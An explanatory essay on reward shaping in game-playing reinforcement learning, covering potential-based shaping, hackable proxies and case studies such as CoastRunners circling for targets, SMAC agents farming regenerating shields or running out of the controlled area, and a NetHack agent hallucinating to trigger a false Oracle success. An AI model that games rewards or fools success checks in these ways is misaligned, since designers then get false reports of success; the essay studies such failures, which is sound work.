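KataGo caps its reward for points, so no margin can make a loss worth more than a win. Without such a cap, a chess agent can learn to prefer losing. Suppose its designer pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent also receives 0.1 for every point of material it gains and pays 0.1 for every point it loses. There is no discounting. Two games might then go as follows:

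| Game | Reward for the result | Reward for material | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains 14 points of material, then loses | −1 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Agent gives up its queen and gives checkmate | +1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Training on this reward favours the lost game. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) warn of the same problem with a chess agent that earns +1 for every piece it captures.

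Players who are 14 points ahead seldom lose, so the agent would rarely face exactly this choice, but the reward also distorts more ordinary decisions. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, and losing a queen subtracts 0.9, so if there are no draws, the agent would give up as much as 0.9/2, or 45 percentage points, of winning probability to keep its queen. It would rather keep the queen and win half its games, for an average return of 0, than sacrifice it and win 90%, for an average of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

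### Smaller weights

An obvious remedy is to reduce the reward for material. At 0.01 per point, the lost game returns −0.86 and the queen sacrifice returns +0.91, so the agent prefers to win. A queen now has the same value as an increase in the probability of winning of 4.5 percentage points if the alternative is a loss, or 9 percentage points if it is a draw.

The agent will still make some wrong choices. If a queen sacrifice wins 90% of the time, a quiet move wins 87%, and all other games are lost, the sacrifice has an average return of 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71 and the quiet move 0.74, so the agent plays the quiet move. At 0.001 per point it would choose correctly here but still refuse a queen sacrifice that added less than 0.45 percentage points to its chance of winning.

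If an agent maximises the combined reward, its average result can fall short of the best possible by at most the weight times the extra material it collects compared with the policy that achieves the best result. If the gap were larger, that policy would have a higher combined return. At a weight of 0.01, an agent that finishes with 10 more points of material per game than that policy can lose at most 0.1 in average result, or 5 percentage points of winning probability.

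However, a smaller reward gives the agent less guidance. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) argues that shrinking an extra reward until the bad behaviour disappears can remove much of the reward's benefit, and does not in general guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Captures in chess eventually run out, which limits the total reward an agent can get from them. If an agent can earn the same reward repeatedly, even a small reward can add up to more than the reward for winning.

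In one well-known example, a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A stricter definition of a touch would have prevented this. Forbes and colleagues trace the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller describe a simulated soccer team that they developed by selecting and recombining programs. Goals were too rare to guide the early stages, so they also gave credit for kicks, but only if the ball rolled out of kicking range. Their paper doesn't mention a vibrating robot.

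The other standard example is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest. Forbes and colleagues retell this slightly differently, with the bicycle riding in small circles near the goal.

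*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, reduces the problem to four positions in a line, with a goal at the end. Each step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns +2 and a step back still earns −1. The agent then gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, so without discounting or a time limit it can always increase its total reward by doing this once more before finishing. Reappearing targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners created a similar opportunity.

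Huang and Ontañón used repeatable rewards to train an agent to defeat a mostly random opponent in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent received 5 points for a win, 7 for each combat unit, and 1 for each resource harvested, among other rewards, so a single combat unit was worth more than winning. In a game they present as typical, the agent built workers and an army and attacked the enemy, but had still not won after 6,000 time steps. Another agent, which learned only from the result but at first often copied the moves of an agent trained on these rewards, was about to win after 440 steps.

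The same reward function also contained a term that the agent could not exploit by repetition. It added 0.2 for each unit of distance that the agent's nearest unit moved toward the enemy base and subtracted the same amount for moving away, so moving back and forth gave no net reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

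F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In chess, we can take the states to be the positions in which it is the agent's turn, and treat an opponent with a fixed policy as part of the environment. If Φ is 0.1 times the agent's material lead and there is no discounting, winning a queen pays 0.9 and losing it again costs 0.9.

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions make each step forward worth −1 + 3 = 2 and each step back worth −1 − 3 = −4. A step forward and a step back now total −2, as they did before the designer added a bonus.

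The theorem states that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, consider a game in which the agent makes three moves, passing from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In a game of N moves, everything cancels except

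γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy. The agent's policy does not affect the starting position s₀, so this amount is the same for all policies and their order does not change. Likewise, from any later position s, the extra rewards change the expected return of every move by −Φ(s), so the best move remains the best.

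Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, good or bad. An agent whose average return is within 0.01 of the maximum with shaping is therefore also within 0.01 of the maximum without it.

The factor γ is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer discounts by 0.99 per move but rewards the agent with the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that wins a queen now and loses it 50 moves later gains 0.9 and then loses 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54, for a net gain of 0.36 from material it didn't keep. Under the correct formula, the reward for the capture is slightly smaller, and the agent receives a penalty of 1% of its potential on each move while it stays a queen ahead. Together, these differences cancel the net gain exactly.

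Rewarding the lead itself would be much worse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping, in which the agent receives Φ at every step instead of a reward for improving it. A chess agent that is a queen ahead would then receive 0.9 on every move, which gives it a reason to postpone checkmate.

### Taking the material back at the end

In the original chess reward, the 0.1 per point of material is already the change in a potential, so gains and losses during the game cancel as the theorem requires. The agent prefers the lost game because of the material balance at the end, which adds 1.4 to the return from the lost game and subtracts 0.9 from the return from the won game.

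Forbes and colleagues explain that this leftover term can change the best policy because the agent's choices affect which final state it reaches. They credit the remedy to a 2017 paper by Grzes, which sets the potential to zero when the game ends, so that the last move cancels the material reward the agent has accumulated.

| Game | Reward for the result | Reward for material during the game | Correction at the end | Return |
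|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains 14 points of material, then loses | −1 | +1.4 | −1.4 | −1 |
| Agent gives up its queen and gives checkmate | +1 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +1 |

The designer has to make this correction after every kind of result. If the agent gave back its material reward only after losses, a draw with 14 extra points would return +1.4, while the win by queen sacrifice would still return +0.1. The agent could then earn more by collecting pieces and accepting a draw. Games that stop at a move limit also need the correction if the training program treats them as finished.

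Without discounting, the final potential can be any number, as long as it is the same for all endings, because only differences between potentials matter. With discounting, it has to be zero, because otherwise the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) would depend on the length of the game, and the agent could increase its return by finishing earlier or later.

### Rewards for moves and for exploration

The theorem of Ng and colleagues requires a potential that depends only on the state. A bonus for castling depends on the move, but the designer can usually replace it with a higher potential for positions in which the king has castled and is safe.

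Other researchers have tried to extend the theorem to rewards that don't fit this form. According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and others proposed a method in 2015 for converting rewards for actions into a potential-based form. In 2022, Behboudian and others proved that the method protected only the first action of a game and later actions could be worse than before.

Rewards for exploration are common in games with sparse rewards, but they can also distract an agent. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, an agent rewarded for seeing what it could not predict got stuck watching a screen of random images. Exploration rewards cause a further difficulty because what counts as new depends on everything the agent has seen in training. Forbes and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to rewards that depend on the agent's history but not on its future actions. In two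 small grid environments, their methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

### Hackable proxies

Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best. The exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A capture bonus in chess that is not potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged, but its form alone doesn't guarantee this.

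In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger consider the ranking of all policies instead of only the best one. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. The chess reward with 0.1 per point is hackable if one policy reliably produces the lost game in the example and another reliably produces the queen sacrifice.

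Their main result is that unhackable proxies are very rare. Suppose the agent can use any policy, including those that choose moves at random, and neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same return. Then the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The geometry that Karwowski and colleagues used helps explain this. If the proxy and the true reward rise in different directions, from any point inside the region of possible policies some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the earlier example, with true objective 2y − x, capturing one more point of material (y) while adding three units of king exposure (x) raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true objective by 1. Random choices matter because they let the agent make small changes in any direction within the region.

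Potential-based shaping with the correction at the end passes this test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Reducing the weight on material from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the two directions closer, but the proxy is still hackable unless they are identical.

The result doesn't apply when the designer chooses among a limited number of policies. Suppose three saved copies of an agent win 50%, 60% and 70% of their games and finish with average material leads of 2, 5 and 5 points. The best two tie on material, but no copy has a larger average lead than one that wins more often, so material is unhackable for these three copies.

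Hackability is also a much weaker condition than over-optimisation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training never moves from the better one to the worse. Nearly all the randomly drawn proxies that Karwowski and colleagues tested would count as hackable, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of their experiments.

### Several players

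The proof so far assumes a fixed opponent, but many game-playing agents learn by self-play. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping leaves the *Nash equilibria* unchanged. These are sets of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy.

The cancellation also works with two players. Whatever policy Black uses, shaping changes the return of each of White's policies by the same amount, so White's best reply stays the same. Black's best reply to White also stays the same, even if the two players have different potentials. In a later paper, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko consider potentials that change over time. Forbes and colleagues report that the guarantee still holds for these.

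A game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the players learn. This is not a problem in chess, where all equilibria have the same expected result because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, some equilibria can be better for everyone than others. Devlin and Kudenko say that shaping can improve the final performance of a group of agents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

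### Shaping as a first guess

Sutton and Barto recommended putting a designer's knowledge into an agent's initial value function instead of its reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for some learning methods, potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as this initialization.

The proof concerns agents that keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return from each move in each position. Suppose one agent starts with every Q-value at zero and receives shaping rewards, while another receives no shaping rewards but starts with a Q-value of Φ(s) for every move in position s. If both learn from the same games, they adjust their Q-values identically.

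If each agent wins a knight from a level position, with Φ set to 0.1 times the material lead and no discounting, both raise their estimate for the capture by the same amount. The agent with shaping receives a reward of 0.3 and estimates the future reward from the new position at 0, while the other agent receives no reward but estimates the future reward at 0.3.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every move in a position, so the same move looks best in both. The move probabilities under the usual exploration methods are also the same for both tables, because they depend only on the differences between Q-values.

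This equivalence gives another reason to set the potential to zero at the end of the game. A finished game offers no future reward, so its initial value should be zero.

Wiewiora advises designers who store values in a table to set the initial values and leave the reward alone. Large games require a neural network, and a designer can't set its output for each position separately, so shaping may still be useful there. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial values if the potential changes during training.

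### What the theorem does not promise

Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on how well the potential estimates the best return the agent could achieve from each state. If the estimate is exact, as Klassen notes, the remaining values the agent has to learn are all zero. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used an agent that had to cross a grid, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. They estimated the potential from the distance to the goal, adjusted for the unreliable moves. They report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

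A bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if an agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time it needs to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values, that time grows much more slowly, at least in environments without randomness.

Material in chess is a useful first guess in most positions, but it is misleading about sacrifices. Suppose the agent could give up its queen and force checkmate a few moves later. With shaping, the sacrifice brings an immediate reward of -0.9. The checkmate brings 1.9, which is 1 for the win plus 0.9 for the correction, but the agent has to find the checkmate and carry the credit back to the sacrifice before it learns that the sacrifice is worthwhile. Until then, it will tend to avoid the sacrifice and so have fewer chances to discover the checkmate. Without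 shaping, the sacrifice would start level with the other moves. Shaping does not change the best policy, but it makes this part of it harder to find.

Training in a game as large as chess will probably stop before the agent reaches the best policy. The theorem doesn't determine which policy the agent will have by then, and the agent may still overvalue material. Any harm this does to its results will show up in its average shaped return over whole games, because that return differs from the average result only by a constant (again without discounting). With the uncorrected reward of 0.1 per point, by contrast, an agent can increase its return while winning fewer games. Straka and colleagues' agents in Generals.io allow a comparison of training with and without shaping in a game much larger than a grid.

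Shaping also can't repair a wrong reward, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward. In Osei's (2026) *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, an agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping to help the agent find the dirt and the bin. After 500 training games, the agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

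Osei then trained another agent with demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. This agent delivered two of the four patches and covered none. Both agents trained and played on a single layout, and Osei had to know how an agent could cheat before choosing the penalty. The corresponding mistake in chess would be to use captured material as the main reward and add potential-based shaping, because the best policy would still be the one that captures the most material.

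## Agents that collected points or resources instead of winning

Like Osei's cleaning agent, some agents in video games have earned rewards without doing what their designers wanted, for example by collecting points or minerals instead of winning. Most of these games are too long for an agent to learn much from the result alone, so researchers rewarded something the game already counted.

An agent that collects points but loses may have been too weak to win under any reward. Showing that the proxy caused the loss requires a comparison, ideally with the same agent trained against the same opponent on a different reward. Few of the well-known cases include such a comparison.

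### StarCraft II agents that only mined

A player wins a full game of StarCraft II by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained some agents only on the game's result and others on changes in the *Blizzard score*, which the game shows to players at the end.

The Blizzard score adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises it, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending 50 minerals on a soldier leaves it unchanged, because the soldier counts for as much as the minerals did.

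The opponent's losses don't affect the score. Suppose an agent attacks with ten soldiers worth 50 points each, loses six and destroys the opponent's last building. It wins the game, but its score falls by 300 and it can't mine any more because the game is over. If it had kept the soldiers at home, it would have lost no points and gone on mining.

Vinyals and colleagues tried three network designs with each reward. They ran 100 experiments per design, with different settings and 600 million training steps each. The agents played against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and any game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie.

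Most of the agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. The agents trained on the game's result didn't find a workable strategy either. The most successful of them played Terran, a side that can lift its buildings off the ground, and moved its buildings out of the enemy's range. This made it hard for the weak opponent to win before time ran out. A tie is better than a loss, so the agent was doing what its designers had asked.

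No agent learned to win a single game with either reward. The Blizzard score therefore didn't help, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it made the agents win less often.

The agents may not have been able to build much in any case. Vinyals and colleagues also trained them on short tasks. One task rewarded them for building marines, a basic type of soldier, and allowed only the actions needed to do so. The best trained design averaged 6 marines, compared with 138 for a novice human player. Another task rewarded the total resources collected, and the best design averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for the same human. Building more workers would have increased the agents' income, but only the best agent of one design learned to do it.

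The agents that just kept mining probably weren't close to the highest possible Blizzard score. They seem to have stopped at a local optimum, where most unskilled attempts at anything else would take workers away from the minerals and immediately lower the score. They never raised the proxy score far enough for this to count as over-optimisation.

### StarCraft II agents that could win

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, made the same game much easier to learn. They used a small map and only two types of soldier. Their agent chose sequences of clicks that expert players often use, instead of single clicks. One network controlled the base, another controlled the army, and a third selected every eight seconds which of the two should act. Trained with a reward the researchers designed, the best version won 93 of 100 games against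 the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

These agents could win, so comparing their rewards is more informative. Pang and colleagues trained one version on the Blizzard score against the second-easiest of the game's ten opponents. They found that the score and the win rate didn't always rise together, especially against weak opponents. An agent trying to raise its score might ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and "lose the best opportunity to win". The same kind of agent won 99 of 100 games against the second-easiest opponent when it was trained on the researchers' own reward and later against harder opponents.

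Among the StarCraft II results, this is the best evidence that a proxy kept an agent from winning games it could have won. But the test covers only one version of the agent at one level of difficulty, and Pang and colleagues don't count the missed attacks. They also don't explain why the problem was worse against weak opponents. Waiting may do more harm against a weak opponent, because the agent could have beaten it early, whereas beating a strong opponent requires a large economy anyway.

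Their own reward also contained proxies. It rewarded workers, buildings and soldiers during the game, then the final result, with a penalty for taking too long. In another version, which used separate parts of the Blizzard score, the base network earned points for the value of its own units and buildings, and the army network for the value of those it destroyed. This version performed only slightly worse, so the information in the game's score was useful once the reward also covered destroying the enemy and the result itself.

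The result alone worked about as well as their own reward against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against the strongest one that doesn't cheat.

Some of Pang and colleagues' agents also left games unfinished because they could not find the last enemy buildings, which could look like neglect. One version won fewer than half its games at three middling levels of difficulty and tied many of the rest, usually because it had not found a few hidden buildings. When Pang and colleagues added an option to attack a fixed list of likely places, the win rates at those levels rose to between 97% and 100%. A different reward might not have helped the agents find the buildings.

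### Shields that grow back

Researchers often use small StarCraft II battles instead of the full game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC, 2019) provides a standard set of these battles, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damage and kills because agents find it hard to learn without them. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as "prohibitively hard in most tasks".

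The reward for damage caused trouble with the Protoss, a side whose units have shields. A shield absorbs damage before the unit loses any health, and it grows back after the unit has been out of combat for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, describes what happened in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such stories. The agents had chances to kill Protoss units but left them alive, waited for their shields to recover, and then attacked them again.

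*High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) gives SMAC's default bonuses as 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing all the enemies. Suppose agents also earn one point for each unit of health or shield they remove, and the last enemy has a shield of 50 that regenerates. Removing the shield five times earns them 250 points, more than the 210 in bonuses for killing that enemy and finishing the battle. They can still collect those bonuses if they kill the enemy before time runs out.

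This reward has the same flaw as the one that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go in circles, because it did not penalize the agents when a shield came back.

Samvelyan gives no win rates, so we don't know whether this behavior made the agents lose battles or only delayed their wins. He says they passed up kills they could have made, which suggests the reward, rather than a lack of skill, was at least partly responsible.

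SMAC's designers fixed this problem, but a reward based only on winning led to a different one. According to Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, the agents' rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched some battles, it found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft II's own computer player then took over their units and fought competently. This was a good way to win, but the team wanted the agents to learn to fight, so it changed what happened at the boundary.

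### Circling for targets in CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). OpenAI's researchers used the game to test agents that learn racing games, and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. This was also more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

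The CoastRunners agent was much better at maximising its proxy than the StarCraft II agents that only mined. It scored higher than human players, but had to give up the race to do so. This makes it one of the clearest examples of an agent maximising a proxy at the expense of the true objective, although OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with an agent trained to finish the race.

DeepMind (2020) used the boat-racing game CoastRunners to illustrate how a shaping reward can change the best policy if it isn't potential-based. The example is a little misleading because, according to OpenAI, the game rewarded hitting targets and gave no separate reward for finishing the race. Making the target reward potential-based would have stopped the agent from circling to hit targets repeatedly, but wouldn't have given it a reason to race.

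The agent's behavior depended on the layout of the course as well as the reward. Dharna and colleagues argue that with the targets in slightly different places, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. A designer who tested the same scoring rule on such a course might have concluded that it was safe.

### Points in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game first released in 1987. To win, the player has to go down through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface, which players call *ascending*. The levels are different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon. The score rises along the way as the player kills monsters, collects gold and reaches deeper levels.

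Winning NetHack is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that would have nothing to learn from. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which adapted the game for training agents, therefore recommended maximizing the score as the best task for comparing methods. It also questioned whether rewarding the score would be enough to teach an agent to win.

In NetHack, score is strongly related to winning on average but is an unreliable guide in individual games. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20,000 winning games by human players had an average score of 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. The best program in the 2021 competition scored more than 30,000, higher than some winning scores, in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of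 the easier characters, without coming close to winning.

The competition ranked programs by how many times they ascended, then by median score, then by average score. Ascending was the true objective, but no program did it, so the median score decided the ranking.

A median does not depend on how high the best scores are. If a program scores 300, 400, 500, 600 and 30,000 in five games, its median is 500. Raising the 30,000 to a million leaves the median at 500, but raising the 400 to 550 increases it to 550. The competition made every program play a range of characters, so teams had good reason to concentrate on their weaker ones.

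Several programs stayed on the first level, where a weak character meets fewer dangerous monsters. Food is limited there, which Hambro and colleagues think helps explain why so many characters starved. Some programs also quit a game after reaching a certain score, which left more time for their other games. Two of the leading programs quit 44% and 46% of their games.

Dharna and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law at work in agents that "learned" to camp on early levels and kill monsters. The law fits, but in at least some cases the programmers, rather than an agent in training, probably responded to the measure. The three best programs were hand-written, and Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the top levels as intentional.

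Staying on the first level can also be sensible preparation, and it becomes a problem only if the character never leaves. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed there until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down quickly.

Training on the score can also produce the opposite mistake. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained only on the score hurried down to collect gold and the points for reaching new levels, then met monsters its character was too weak to fight. The score rewards both killing monsters and going deeper, so a program's behaviour depends on which is easier for it. In the competition, it also depended on the use of the median.

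Playing for score almost certainly kept none of these programs from winning. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, less than a thousandth of the average in winning human games. At most, the programs got less far through the dungeon than they otherwise would have.

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions count achievements along the way instead of points. Researchers who work with language models have since begun to separate the reward from the measure of success. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), language-model agents are still rewarded for changes in score, but their play is judged mainly by a separate progress score. Depth alone would be too crude a measure of progress, because players sometimes have to backtrack or explore side branches. A separate measure can reveal that an agent is only collecting points, as long as the agent isn't also trained on that measure.

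### Hallucinating the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also tried to replace NetHack's score with a better reward. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages from the game and asked which described the better event. They then trained a second model to turn these preferences into rewards. For example, the agent might earn more for killing a monster than for bumping into a wall.

To stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, the researchers divided the reward for each message by N^β, where N is the number of times the message had appeared so far in the game and β controls how quickly the reward falls. If β is 1, the tenth appearance earns a tenth as much as the first.

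An agent trained only on these rewards scored higher than one trained on the game score itself. It killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. As with the StarCraft II agents that only mined, training directly on the score did not produce an agent especially good at raising it.

A problem arose when Klissarov and colleagues added a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Their agent succeeded about 30% of the time, though Dharna and colleagues later reported the figure as 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human players.

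The agent stayed on the first level instead of going to the Oracle. It killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. To a hallucinating character, the appearance of every monster constantly changes. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success wrongly recorded one.

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because the agent behaved sensibly when trained on the language model's preferences alone and went wrong only when they added the reward for finding the Oracle. They suspected that the preferences had helped the agent explore, so it found a rare feature of the game that earlier agents had missed. If so, a faulty reward can look safe when tested with weak agents.

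We can't tell how often the agent would have found the real Oracle without this trick. The more obvious harm was the false success rate, which made the agent seem to have solved a problem it had avoided.

OpenAI's researchers trained a Minecraft agent on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. If the agent clicked on a recipe and closed the menu at the right moment, an item appeared in its inventory without being crafted. The item was unusable, but the agent received the reward. It learned to make fake crafting tables, and without a real one it couldn't make a pickaxe.

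Another version of the agent, which had extra training on the first few minutes of human games, avoided this problem. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers attributed this to its already knowing how to make basic items properly. It could then reach more valuable rewards that required real tools, which made the fake ones less attractive. Whether the reward helped or harmed an agent therefore depended on what the agent could already do.

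### Repeatable rewards, safe hoarding and neglected endings

Many of these failures follow one of three patterns, although some cases fit more than one.

With *repeatable rewards*, an agent can earn more by repeating the same behavior than by making progress. Examples include SMAC's shields, CoastRunners' targets, and a reward for exploration in Pokémon Red. Whidden, a programmer, rewarded his agent for seeing new screens. It left the first room quickly but then stopped outside to watch the animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different images. When he required screens to differ more before they counted as new, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This change makes it fairly clear that the original reward had been keeping the agent from exploring further.

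*Safe hoarding* happens when an agent protects its points or resources because trying to win would put them at risk. The StarCraft II agents that only mined are an example, though they may also have been unable to do much else. The NetHack programs that stayed on the first level are another, but some of their programmers had chosen this strategy.

In the remaining pattern, *neglected endings*, an agent builds up an advantage but doesn't use it to finish the game. Pang and colleagues' agents missed chances to attack because the Blizzard score didn't reward destroying the enemy. Huang and Ontañón's μRTS agent built an army but was slow to win with it. CoastRunners fits both this pattern and the first, because the game gave no direct reward for reaching the finish.

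With the hallucinated Oracle and the fake crafting tables, the designers rewarded a sensible goal, but the program that checked for it could wrongly register it as met. Neither case fits any of these patterns.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often proxies fail in practice. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because they were surprising, so they would have left out an agent that trained on points and learned to play well. Ordinary failures are probably missing too, because researchers who notice strange behaviour often correct the reward and rerun the experiment, and they may not mention the failure in the final paper.

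The results from full games of StarCraft II are less affected by this selection, because both teams set out to compare rewards and would probably have reported any result. Their findings are also less dramatic. In one study, using the score as a reward didn't help agents that couldn't win anyway, and in the other it made some agents slow to attack.

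## Keeping intermediate rewards subordinate to winning

The StarCraft II agents trained on the game's score mostly mined minerals, but those trained only on the result didn't learn to win either. Many designers therefore keep intermediate rewards and try to make winning count for more. They have set the rewards' weights by hand, evolved the weights by counting wins, and removed the rewards partway through training. Another option is to limit how far an agent can move from a style of play that already works.

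### Why a different reward can win more games

Sutton and Barto noted that the best reward for a limited agent can differ from its designer's goal. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto developed this idea in two papers from 2009 and 2010. They defined an agent's optimal reward as the one that leads that agent to do best by the designer's measure. An agent with unlimited foresight and training time needs no reward except the game's result.

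OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. In one experiment in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) started with a version that had a discount factor of 0.9993 per action, giving it a horizon of about three minutes. At the start of a game, a win 45 minutes away counts for 0.9993²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its full value, or less than a millionth, while a reward one minute away keeps 73%. If this agent were rewarded only for winning, its early moves would have almost no effect on its return.

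A longer horizon reduces this problem. When Berner and colleagues continued training the agent with longer horizons, it won more games, up to the longest horizons they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes). But they expected only agents that already played well to plan long-term. A beginner may need rewards that a stronger agent doesn't, so the best reward can change during training.

### Weights set by hand: OpenAI Five

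In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Along the way, heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger, and destroy towers and barracks.

OpenAI's team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of the rewards:

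| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |

The hero receives separate rewards for the gold and experience that come with killing an enemy, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill only reduces the total reward.

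A barracks is worth more than a win in this table. However, the program multiplies every reward except the one for the result by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.216, or about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Berner and colleagues added this factor for a different reason. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that they earn far more rewards then, and without the factor, training concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening. The factor also makes winning more important relative to everything else as the game goes on, although it sets no cap on the total from other events, as KataGo's score term does.

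The program also subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes collect 500 gold, each earns 3 and loses 3, so neither team gains anything. The Blizzard score in StarCraft II had no such correction. A Dota 2 team that collects gold faster than its opponents can still gain by prolonging the game, but the time factor shrinks this gain as the game goes on.

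Five heroes on one team create a further problem. If each hero keeps its own rewards, it has little reason to make sacrifices for the others. If they share everything, a hero receives rewards for events it had nothing to do with, which makes credit assignment harder. OpenAI Five uses a compromise called *team spirit*. A hero that earns ρ, on a team whose average is ρ̄, receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

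where τ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero dies to protect its team, at a cost of 1, and this lets each of its four teammates earn 1.5. The team average is (−1 + 4 × 1.5)/5 = 1. Leaving out the enemy team's rewards, the heroes receive:

| Team spirit τ | Hero who died | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

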